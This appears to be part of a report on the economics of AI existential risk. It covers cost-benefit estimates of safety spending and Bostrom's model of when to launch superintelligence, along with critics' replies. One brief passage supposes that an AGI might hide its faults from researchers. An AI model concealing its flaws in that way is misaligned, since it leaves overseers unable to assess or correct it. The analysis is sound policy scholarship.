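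The inputs don't quite match the definition. Ord's figures for AI and pandemics are for existential catastrophes, so the AI figure includes some futures in which people survive, and the pandemic figure leaves out plagues from which humanity would recover. Most of the danger from AI may also come after this decade, although Shulman and Thornley think better preparation will partly offset this.

### The package and its price

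Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year package of precautions. More than 90% of the money would go to pandemic precautions, including prototype vaccines, protective equipment, safer laboratories and an observatory to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. The package also includes up to $10 billion for reducing the risk of nuclear war, for example by taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert, and up to $10 billion for research on AI safety and governance. The items add up to $319.6 billion, but Shulman and Thornley assume a cost of $400 billion to be conservative.

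They assume that the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They have no model that produces this number. Instead they ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our present evidence, and suggest that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The rest is multiplication:

1. A cut of 0.1 points, times five-ninths, lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
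2. Across 330 million people, that saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The benefit comfortably exceeds the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth $517 billion to them alone. Less cautious assumptions (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate) raise the benefit to $8.05 trillion, more than twenty times the cost. Neither figure includes benefits to people outside the United States.

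The margin is smaller if we value years of life instead of lives. If a year in good health is worth $100,000, the benefit of a 0.1-point cut is $412 billion, which is just enough to justify the package. At $50,000, a threshold that American health researchers often cite, the benefit is halved and the package as a whole fails the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure has no particular justification and that nobody has updated it for inflation since the 1990s. They also think many of the individual measures would pass even at that value.

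The case for most of the spending doesn't depend on guesses about unprecedented disasters. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. The measures against pandemics cost less than that. AI disasters have no similar record, so the AI part of the package needs a separate argument.

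### The sum for AI alone

Shulman and Thornley don't publish a separate sum for AI, but it is easy to run one with their method. A constant risk of 10% per century is

$$1 - 0.9^{1/10} \approx 1.05\%$$

per decade. If the catastrophe killed everyone, an American's chance of dying in it within ten years would be about 1%. If it killed five-ninths of the population, the chance would be a little under 0.6%.

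On the cautious assumptions above, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $517 billion to living Americans. The $10 billion for AI safety and governance would therefore pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 0.002 percentage points, or one in 52,000, which is about one part in 540 of the total risk. That looks like a small reduction to require, though nobody can measure whether a research programme has achieved it.

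Spending is harder to justify when the risk is lower. LeCun puts the chance of doom below 0.01%. If we read that as 0.01% over a century, the risk per decade is about 0.001%, and removing all of it would be worth only about $5 billion to living Americans. Someone who agreed with LeCun should therefore reject even this modest budget, unless they also counted future generations or people in other countries.

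### Overshooting

That limit is an advantage if the aim is to advise a democratic government. Shulman and Thornley argue that the longtermist argument goes too far, and they give examples of what a government that followed it could do. It could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from any technology that carried even a very small risk. It could build self-sustaining underground colonies, cut their residents off from the world, and train them to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts, and voters would soon remove it.

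They argue that little would be lost by following cost-benefit analysis instead, because it would already fund the best ways of reducing existential risk, and further measures would achieve less. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, making the overall risk 1%. Safer research might halve the first probability, and early detection might halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the overall risk by half a percentage point, but adding the second would reduce it by only another quarter of a point.

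The argument that cost-benefit analysis and longtermism support similar policies is less convincing for AI than for pandemics. If safety research works, a government guided by cost-benefit analysis will fund it, and a longtermist will have little to add. But if the only effective precaution were to halt AI development for fifty years, living people would lose decades of medical and economic benefits. They might reasonably refuse, while a longtermist might still want the halt.

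Refuges, large and well-stocked shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild, are a clearer case of disagreement. They would save hardly any of the people alive today, so they do badly in a calculation that counts only lives saved soon. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists may still try to persuade their fellow citizens to pay for them. Regulators already count some moral commitments of this kind. The Justice Department, for example, has considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year towards humanity's survival, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges. In return, Shulman and Thornley argue, longtermists should promise not to push governments any further than citizens are willing to pay.

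Ord doesn't accept that longtermism demands too much. He argues that many people believe everyone matters equally wherever they were born, without committing their governments to ruinous sacrifices for foreigners. Similarly, someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still limit what a government may force on its citizens. He would also count people as longtermists if they are moved by Burke's idea of a partnership between generations, and their concern needn't grow with the number of future people. His own proposal is moderate. The world spends less than a thousandth of 1% of its income on existential risks. He would raise that at least a hundredfold, to more than the world spends on ice cream, and perhaps eventually to 1%.

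Shulman and Thornley object to the best-known longtermist argument, which appeals to the enormous number of possible future lives, and they acknowledge that some longtermists reject its premises. Ord is right that a longtermist can accept limits on sacrifice. But then those limits determine the budget, and a government still needs a way to decide how much risk reduction each billion dollars must buy, which cost-benefit analysis provides. In practice the sums are not far apart. Ord noted that $400 billion is about 2% of one year's American GDP, or 0.2% a year over ten years.

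### Jones's model

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, argues for much higher spending in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit its spread. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous, though Jones doesn't claim that Americans gave up the right amount. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the money could remove the whole risk, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year for twenty years.

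His model allows for the likelihood that it can't. A typical person has an income $y$ and divides it between consumption $c$ and spending on safety $x$. At the end of a period of about ten years, everyone dies with probability $\delta(x)$, which falls as $x$ rises. The person chooses $x$ to maximise

$$u(c) + (1-\delta(x))\,\beta V, \qquad c + x = y,$$

where $u(c)$ is the benefit of consuming now, $V$ is the value of the rest of the person's life, and $\beta$ discounts it because it comes later. The best choice is the point at which another dollar on safety does as much good as another dollar of consumption. If $s$ is the share of income that goes on safety, this condition becomes

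$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times \frac{\beta V}{u'(c)\,c}.$$

The right-hand side has three factors. The first, $\eta$, measures how well spending works: it is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the risk itself. The third is the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption, which is about 180, because $10 million is about 180 times the average American's annual consumption of $56,000. Jones suggests 0.01 as a low value for $\eta$ and 1% for the risk, so that

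$$0.01 \times 1\% \times 180 = 1.8\%.$$

Jones takes this as a rough lower bound on the share of GDP to spend. For more exact answers, he assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that half, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75% (slides, August 2025). The best share is then 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years. The table shows how this share changes when one assumption changes.

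| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| At most a fifth of the risk can be eliminated | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random, including risks between zero and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was nearly always exactly zero, because the risk was very small or the spending did very little. At the baseline, for instance, the best share falls to zero if the risk is 0.1% or if spending is five times less effective. The 8.1% average may not be the best single budget, because a government has to set its budget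 before it knows which values are correct.

The model assumes that each person cares only about their own life. A later extension adds foreign aid as a third use of income, since countries already pay to save strangers abroad and preventing extinction would save those strangers too. Including even this modest altruism raises the lower bound from 1.8% to about 4%, still without counting anyone unborn. This result doesn't show that AI safety saves lives more cheaply than global health charities do.

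The study has since appeared as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI* (University of Chicago Press), where Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers. In an interview for Stanford, reported by Gilson (2026), he put this at more than $310 billion a year and said the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

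### What the money would buy

The baseline answer is hard to reconcile with the reasoning that leads up to it. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years comes to about 1.6 years' GDP, or $134,000 per person. This lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. Even removing the entire risk would be worth only $100,000, so a selfish person wouldn't pay $134,000 to reduce it.

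The equation for the best share counts ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost, which seems to be the source of the problem. If we count the cost of all ten years and keep the other baseline assumptions, the best share falls to zero. It becomes positive only when the risk over the decade exceeds about 2.4%, and it reaches 15.8% when the risk is 10%.

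The rough lower bound is also smaller. Multiplying $10 million by a 1% risk and by 0.01 gives $1,000 per person, which is 1.8% of one year's consumption, not of every year's. The economist Danial Lashkari gets the same $1,000 in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, where he puts question marks beside the assumed 0.01. For all Americans, that is about $340 billion, close to the cost of Shulman and Thornley's package, although their package covers three dangers.

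So the method justifies spending hundreds of billions of dollars more easily than tens of trillions, and even the smaller sum is justified only if the first dollars reduce the risk enough. On Jones's baseline curve, $400 billion would lower the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to lower it by at least 0.1 points, more than twenty times as much. On Jones's curve, the first $10 billion for AI would lower the risk by about one in 900,000, but it would have to lower it by one in 52,000 to be justified.

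His curve may well be too pessimistic about small budgets. It treats the first billion dollars as barely more useful than the hundredth billion. But Shulman and Thornley put current spending on the most extreme AI risks at less than $100 million a year, which suggests that the cheapest and most promising work still lacks money. Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound, a one in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe for each $1 billion, would be enough to justify the spending. All these figures are judgements, though, because no experiment shows how much a dollar of safety research lowers the chance of extinction. It might not lower it at all if researchers never find a way to control a superintelligence.

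Reducing the risk from AI may mean delaying its benefits, and that loss could matter more than the money spent. Lashkari doubts that we can separate spending on safety from the pace of AI development, since most of the leading proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. The economist Joshua Gans thinks the only known way to reduce the risk is to slow AI's improvement dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right about the method, the loss to weigh is the benefits people would miss while they waited. Jones examined that trade-off in 2024, and Bostrom returned to it in 2026. Jones lists slowing down as one possible strategy, along with a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research.

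### How much risk to assume

The corrected baseline justifies no spending at a risk of 1% and spending 15.8% of GDP at 10%, so the result depends heavily on the forecast. Jones supports his figure with the 2023 AI Impacts survey, whose median was 5%. But that survey asked about permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and didn't limit the question to the next ten years. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, which suggests somewhat less than 1% over a decade for an event far less severe than extinction. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within the decade would justify spending on the scale Jones recommends, if the money worked as well as Jones assumes.

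*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that studies like Jones's assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without explaining what it would gain. Gans says a superintelligence might kill us because it felt threatened, but we are unlikely to threaten something so useful to us. However, a superintelligence that wanted our resources, or was careless of us, could kill us without feeling threatened. In any case, Jones's model needs only a probability of extinction, so someone who expects misaligned AI to be mostly harmless can enter a lower one.

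*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that even a planner who set the relevant probabilities of doom at 1% would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger. The paper describes 1% as consistent with LeCun's low estimates, but that is a hundred times the 0.01% this report uses for him above. The planner also weighs welfare over an infinite future, so the result can't show what living people should pay for their own sake.

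Lashkari raises the possibility that people dislike not knowing the odds, as well as the danger itself. They might then plan for the worst plausible probability instead of an average one. If the plausible range runs from 0.01% to 10%, planning for 10% would greatly increase the budget. But the effect of the spending is just as uncertain. In the worst case, the risk is high and nothing reduces it, so extra caution doesn't automatically favour spending more.

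### One death multiplied by everyone

All these calculations treat extinction as many separate deaths. Economists estimated the value of a statistical life from risks of around one in 10,000, and a 1% risk is a hundred times larger. A person who pays $1,000 to avoid the smaller risk may not have $100,000 to avoid the larger one. Jones's model partly allows for this, because losing each further dollar reduces well-being more as consumption falls. Shulman and Thornley avoid most of the problem because their package changes each person's risk by only about five or six in 10,000.

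It is harder to know whether people would pay more or less to avoid a risk if everyone would die together. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. Someone who counts only living people can answer that it nearly is, but the person at risk might still see a difference. A mother may pay more to avoid a danger that would also kill her children. But part of what people fear about dying is leaving dependants behind, and extinction would leave nobody to grieve or go hungry. Wages in dangerous jobs don't measure either effect.

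In *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025), a comment on Jones's chapter, the economist Judith Chevalier looks for evidence in what governments already spend on a danger of this kind, asteroid impacts. By her generous estimate, the United States has spent $3 billion on planetary defence since 2015, including a 2022 mission in which NASA changed a harmless asteroid's path. She guesses that this spending halved the chance of an impact that would devastate the country, cutting it by about 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. For a population of 340 million, that is roughly $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million at which Jones values a life ten years from now.

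At $0.75 million a life, Shulman and Thornley's package would fail a cost-benefit test, and the $10 billion for AI would have to lower the risk by about one in 5,500 to pass. But government budgets are poor evidence of what people value. Chevalier cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 60% of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's highest priority and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it at all. She suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths, or may find small probabilities hard to judge. The survey fits the second explanation better. She also found that the government's 2026 budgets maintained spending on planetary defence but cut spending on AI risk.

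Even a public that accepted the full $10 million might not get the spending it wanted. Preventing extinction protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing, whereas a country that buys vaccines can give them to its own citizens first. Chevalier expects other nations to leave the expense to the United States, or to press ahead with AI themselves while the Americans slow down. Shulman and Thornley's calculation still holds despite this free riding because it counts only American lives, so the United States has a reason to pay even if nobody else does. But on their cautious figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion for the same 0.1-point cut would be worth buying only if other countries shared the bill.

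## The argument that concern for living people favours building superintelligence soon

Spending on safety reduces living people's consumption, but delaying superintelligence could mean that some of them die, if a well-behaved superintelligence would have cured their diseases. Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argues that this loss of life could justify launching superintelligence at levels of risk that most people would find appalling. It is the strongest case that leaving out future generations changes what we should do about AI, as well as how much is at stake.

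For someone who expects humanity to last another billion years, a ten-year delay loses one hundred-millionth of the future, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than that. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could in theory be justified if they lowered existential risk. But a delay matters much more to people alive now, since an 85-year-old who has to wait ten years for a cure will probably die before it arrives.

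Bostrom adopts a person-affecting stance to find out what follows from it, without claiming that future generations are unimportant. He leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". He thinks it may be one component of a more complicated view, and that it helps to analyse such components one at a time.

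### Life expectancy with and without superintelligence

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that critics of the race to build it sometimes make. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, because about 170,000 people die every day and most of those now alive will be dead within a few decades unless medicine improves enormously.

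His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so he takes the average person to have 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes that it stops people from ageing. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and someone who kept that death rate forever would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching carries a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

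$$(1-x)\times 1{,}400 > 40,$$

which is true for any $x$ below about 97%.

The threshold depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would become $(1-x)\times 60 > 40$, and launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk was below about 33%. That is still far above the AI Impacts median of 10%.

In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on his website, Bostrom calls it "clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the forum version he calls it "plausible", which is more accurate because nobody knows whether a superintelligence could stop ageing. Even if building superintelligence soon would raise our life expectancy, that alone doesn't show that we should take the gamble.

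### Waiting for safer systems

A surgeon might become more skilful while the patient waits, and AI might become safer. Bostrom therefore asks how long people should wait if safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Let $m_0$ be the annual death rate without superintelligence, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5%. Let $m_1$ be the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400, and let $r$ be the rate at which the risk falls. Life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place once the risk has fallen to

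$$P^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}.$$

If the risk falls by 10% a year, $P^*$ is about 19%. Suppose the risk is 20%. Another year of research would lower it by about two percentage points, which would save about 2% of people in expectation. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting would also lose about 2% of people. At lower risks, waiting loses more lives than it saves.

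The table shows the best delay for several starting risks.

| Risk falls each year by | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow progress makes it pointless. The longest delays come from combining a very high starting risk with slow progress. At a starting risk of 99% that falls by 1% a year, the best delay is 35.5 years, and if the risk doesn't fall at all, the model recommends never launching. (For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the paper's table has 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31.)

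The assumed death rate makes waiting look more harmful than it is. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, about 0.75% of the world's population. A constant rate of 2.5% gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it puts far too many deaths in the first few years, because most people die in old age. Putting 0.75% into the formula lowers $P^*$ from 19% to 6%. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the best delay then rises from eight months to about 11 years. The death rate would rise as the people now alive grew older, so 11 years is a little too long, but the best delay is still much closer to a decade than to eight months.

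### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

The other complications in Bostrom's model change the results in both directions. The next table adds them one at a time, with the risk falling by 10% a year. The last column applies the same assumptions to the choice between launching now and never launching.

| Assumptions | Delay at 20% risk | Delay at 50% risk | Delay at 80% risk | Highest risk at which "now" beats "never" |
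|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 97% |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 44% |
| Life is also twice as good after success | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 72% |
| Extra years also have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 61% |

Discounting future years matters most. Someone who cares 3% less about each successive year values 1,400 expected years as much as about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 expected years as much as about 18. For them, successfully building superintelligence would make life less than twice as valuable, rather than 35 times as valuable, so they have less reason to risk building it.

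A better life after success is a reason to hurry, but only up to a point. Once that life is attractive enough, making it a thousand times better adds little reason to hurry, because people mainly want to be alive to receive it. If the improvement is large, discounting can favour an earlier launch, since an impatient person doesn't want to wait for the better life to begin.

People are more cautious about gambling for a longer life if each extra year is worth less to them than the one before. Few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom represents this by making the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics, so that a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much. No one knows whether that estimate still holds at 1,400 years.

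Even with all three adjustments, if the risk starts at 50%, the best policy in the model is to wait 8.4 years and then launch superintelligence with about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

### Giving priority to the worst off

People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and many of them would not live to see a later one. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, as prioritarians do, therefore favours an earlier launch. The average person in a poor country has fewer years left than the average person in a rich country, despite being younger, because life expectancy in poor countries is so much lower.

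One view that would favour a longer delay is that dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living much beyond it adds little. The young would then have the strongest claim to protection, and a life of 1,400 years would be worth hardly more than one of seventy. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients over eighty, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

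The study supports Bostrom's claim that old people value staying alive, but it counts against his assumption that life after success would be twice as good. Someone who would give up at most one month in twelve for excellent health values a year of it at most 9% more than a year in their present condition. Life might still become twice as good, since a superintelligence could offer more than health, but these patients' answers give no reason to expect it.

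### A short pause at the end

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress when developers have an AGI system but haven't yet deployed it widely, because researchers could then study the system itself and use it to help with their work. In one of his examples, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first three or four months after AGI becomes available, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that and 2% from then on. The risk would therefore fall by almost half in the first sixteen months.

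If AGI is five years away, the best pause is about nine months at a starting risk of 20% and about sixteen months at 50%. In both cases, a planner who could make AGI arrive sooner would do so, to reach the productive period earlier. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He also considers safety tests that are much better at detecting very dangerous systems than at telling a 10% risk from a 20% one. The planner launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. In the example with AGI five years away and an uncertain starting risk, this moves the average launch from 1.3 to 3.2 years after AGI becomes available and lowers the average risk from 20.2% to 17.3%. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

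These rates of progress are assumptions. If an AGI system learned to hide its faults, researchers might learn much less from studying it, and hurrying would only bring the danger closer. Competition also limits how long a developer can pause. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, but he estimates that present leads are only a few months. A company three months ahead can't pause for sixteen months without losing its lead, unless its rivals agree to pause too.

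Bostrom doubts that governments could easily arrange this. He lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. For example, research might move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes, or computing power might build up during the pause and cause a sudden leap when it ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent. For these reasons, he writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

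### Jones on growth and longer lives

Jones had found something similar in a 2024 article, *The A.I. Dilemma*. As Bostrom summarises it, a utilitarian planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant chance of extinction each year. If that chance were 1%, for instance, the total risk over twenty years would be about 18%.

The planner's choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. People who are already comfortable may gain little from becoming ten times richer, and extinction would take away everything they have. A planner who sees it this way stops early. But if AI also lowers mortality from other causes, the planner will accept a much larger total risk.

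Longer life has this effect because it adds years, so it isn't subject to the diminishing returns of adding more wealth to each year. Suppose AI halved a constant death rate from 2% to 1% a year. Life expectancy would double from 50 to 100 years, so someone who cared only about life expectancy would accept any one-off risk of extinction below 50%, even if AI made nobody richer.

Bostrom's paper considers the same trade-off but counts only people alive today. He says earlier work, including Jones's article, mostly takes an impersonal perspective, so the article doesn't show what people would choose if they counted only themselves and their contemporaries. Jones's article does show that the case for accepting large risks rests mainly on medical benefits and much less on wealth.

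### Consent and what people want

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom writes nothing about consent. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban. But he thinks developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they take what he calls the most momentous action in human history.

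Bostrom doesn't seem to have answered Häggström directly. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit raised a related objection in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that the surgery analogy leaves the decision to a utilitarian planner and ignores the patient's preferences. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can inform it. He added that the processes that decide when superintelligence is built probably won't be morally ideal or fully legitimate, so it is useful to know which way people might want to push them.

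This explains why the calculation is worth doing, but not why anyone would be entitled to act on it. A patient who agrees to surgery risks only their own life, whereas a company that launches a superintelligence risks the lives of eight billion people, most of whom have never heard of the calculation. If Bostrom is right that they would benefit, advocates of an early launch could try to persuade them.

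Häggström imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects that they would think the question crazy rather than accept even a 1% chance, though this is a guess and he cites no survey. Bostrom notes that what people say they want can differ from what would benefit them, because they may be wrong about the facts, care about other people, or misunderstand their own interests. Häggström accepts that some paternalism can be justified, but not when it means imposing a 95% chance that everyone dies for the sake of radical life extension.

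Kulveit and Häggström also fear that people will use the paper to support more than it proves. Kulveit expected them to quote its slogans as an argument for speed, and to fall back on its narrow assumptions when challenged. *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted the abstract, including the line about the harbour. The abstract states that the analysis takes a person-affecting stance, but a reader who doesn't know the term could easily miss how much it excludes. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis before the one that counts future generations.

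### Who gains and who dies

An average can hide large differences between people. Bostrom assumes that success would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries already have that death rate, so if they care only about how long they live, they lose nothing by waiting another year. They should keep waiting while they are young and the risk is still falling. By contrast, for an 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying this year, the formula favours launching at any risk below about 48% if safety is improving by 10% a year.

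Bostrom acknowledges this conflict. One way to resolve it is to give priority to the worst off, which mostly favours the old and the sick. But a young person could fairly object to being exposed to a risk of extinction for the sake of someone else's cure.

Bostrom's model also assumes that everyone alive would receive the treatment. Suppose half of them never did, because of poverty or where they lived. Average life expectancy after success would fall from 1,400 to 720 years. Launching would still raise the overall average at any extinction risk below about 94%, even though half the world would bear that risk with no prospect of benefit. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country and people who took part in the launch might benefit most, but he leaves questions about who would benefit outside the paper.

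In a footnote, he lets the risk stand for the share of people who die instead of the chance that everyone does. Under the simple model, it would then be worth building a machine that was certain to kill 97% of humanity and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40. Hardly anyone would agree to that, even though it is better in one respect than a 97% chance of extinction, since some people would be sure to survive.

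When a reader raised this case, Bostrom replied that the model shows only under what conditions life expectancy rises, and leaves out many things that matter, including how the gains are distributed. He added that there may be a moral difference between going out and killing people at random and allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. There may be such a difference, but a developer who launches a system believing it has a one in five chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing progress. A simple calculation of life expectancy also can't represent this difference, so appealing to it gives Bostrom's critics as much reason to reject the calculation as it gives him to defend it.

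### Children and the survival of humanity

People who give no weight to possible future generations may still love their children, and may want humanity to continue for reasons like Scheffler's. Bostrom considers the first concern. A grandmother who would gain from an early launch might prefer a later one for her grandchildren's sake, but they might prefer an earlier one for hers, so he expects the two effects to roughly cancel out.

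Kulveit went further in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objecting that ordinary people also want the world not to end and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that AI might help people understand the world better, since most technology is already mysterious to most of its users. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in the analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside.

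Existing people are the ones who wish for humanity to survive, so it is odd to set that wish aside in a paper about what is good for them. The wish also makes a large difference to the answer. With Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, if the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, an immediate launch gives an average life expectancy of 1,120 years and a launch in ten years gives about 1,023. Waiting therefore shortens life expectancy by less than a tenth and lowers the chance of extinction from 20% to 7%. Someone who would give up that much for humanity's survival should wait, even if they aren't a longtermist and don't think humanity's survival matters more than their own.

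Another participant in the discussion asked what earlier generations would have done if they had reasoned this way. On the simple model, people with 30 years left should have risked everyone's life for anything better than a 2% chance of living another 1,400 years. If people in the Middle Ages had been able to take such a gamble and had done so, humanity would probably have ended then. A strict person-affecting view implies that this wouldn't have wronged any of us, since we would never have existed. Many people will take that as a reason to doubt the view, or at least to doubt that it should decide policy on its own.

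### Doubts about living for 1,400 years

The argument might seem to collapse if radical life extension is unlikely, but the simple model needs surprisingly little of it. At a 10% risk of extinction, launching raises life expectancy if success would add about four and a half years to the average life. Even if there is only a 1% chance that a successful superintelligence stops ageing, and otherwise it adds nothing, average life expectancy after success is

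$$0.01\times 1{,}400 + 0.99\times 40 = 53.6 \text{ years},$$

and launching is worthwhile at any risk below about 25%.

Anyone who distrusts the longtermist calculation should be suspicious of this one too. It also uses an enormous payoff to make up for a low probability, though here the payoff is future years for living people instead of future lives. The result also depends heavily on the discount rate. If we discount future years at 3%, the same 1% chance of stopping ageing justifies a risk of only about 0.8%.

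Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would be a reason to wait, since people would then have more time to be patient. He thinks it might make sense to launch AGI in fifty years' time if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. In one of his examples, AGI is already available, the risk is 50% and the best pause is 1.3 years. If the death rate falls during the pause to the level he expects superintelligence to bring, the best pause rises to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 with a discount rate of 1.5%.

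He considers a large fall unlikely in the near term, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. But he doesn't estimate how likely it is over the next few decades. That likelihood matters a great deal, because a 30-year-old who expects good anti-ageing drugs by the age of 70 has much less reason to accept the risk of building superintelligence soon.

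### Timing and spending

Bostrom and Jones (2025) both start from the premise that living people's interest in their own survival is enough to guide policy. Their conclusions may seem to contradict each other, but they answer different questions. Jones treats the arrival of dangerous AI as given and asks how much consumption people should give up to make it safer. His answer is several per cent of GDP, but he leaves out what people would lose if AI came later. Bostrom treats the rate of safety progress as given and asks when to launch, so his model has no safety budget.

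The two answers fit together, because money might speed up safety research. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If it falls by 10% a year, the best plan in Bostrom's basic model is to launch after 9.4 years with a risk of 19%, which gives an average life expectancy of about 910 years. If more funding could make the risk fall by 50% a year, people could launch after 3.9 years with a risk of 3%, and life expectancy would rise to about 1,230 years. Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument therefore has a stronger reason than Jones does to pay for safety research, provided that the money makes the risk fall faster.

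They disagree with supporters of a ban. But on these assumptions, a person who counts only the living can still support a ban if they are as pessimistic as Torres about ever controlling the technology. In Bostrom's basic model, never launching is also the best choice if the risk is 99% and never falls. If future years are discounted at 3% and quality of life doesn't improve, a permanent risk of 50% is enough to make never launching the best choice.

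## What the case loses when future generations are left out

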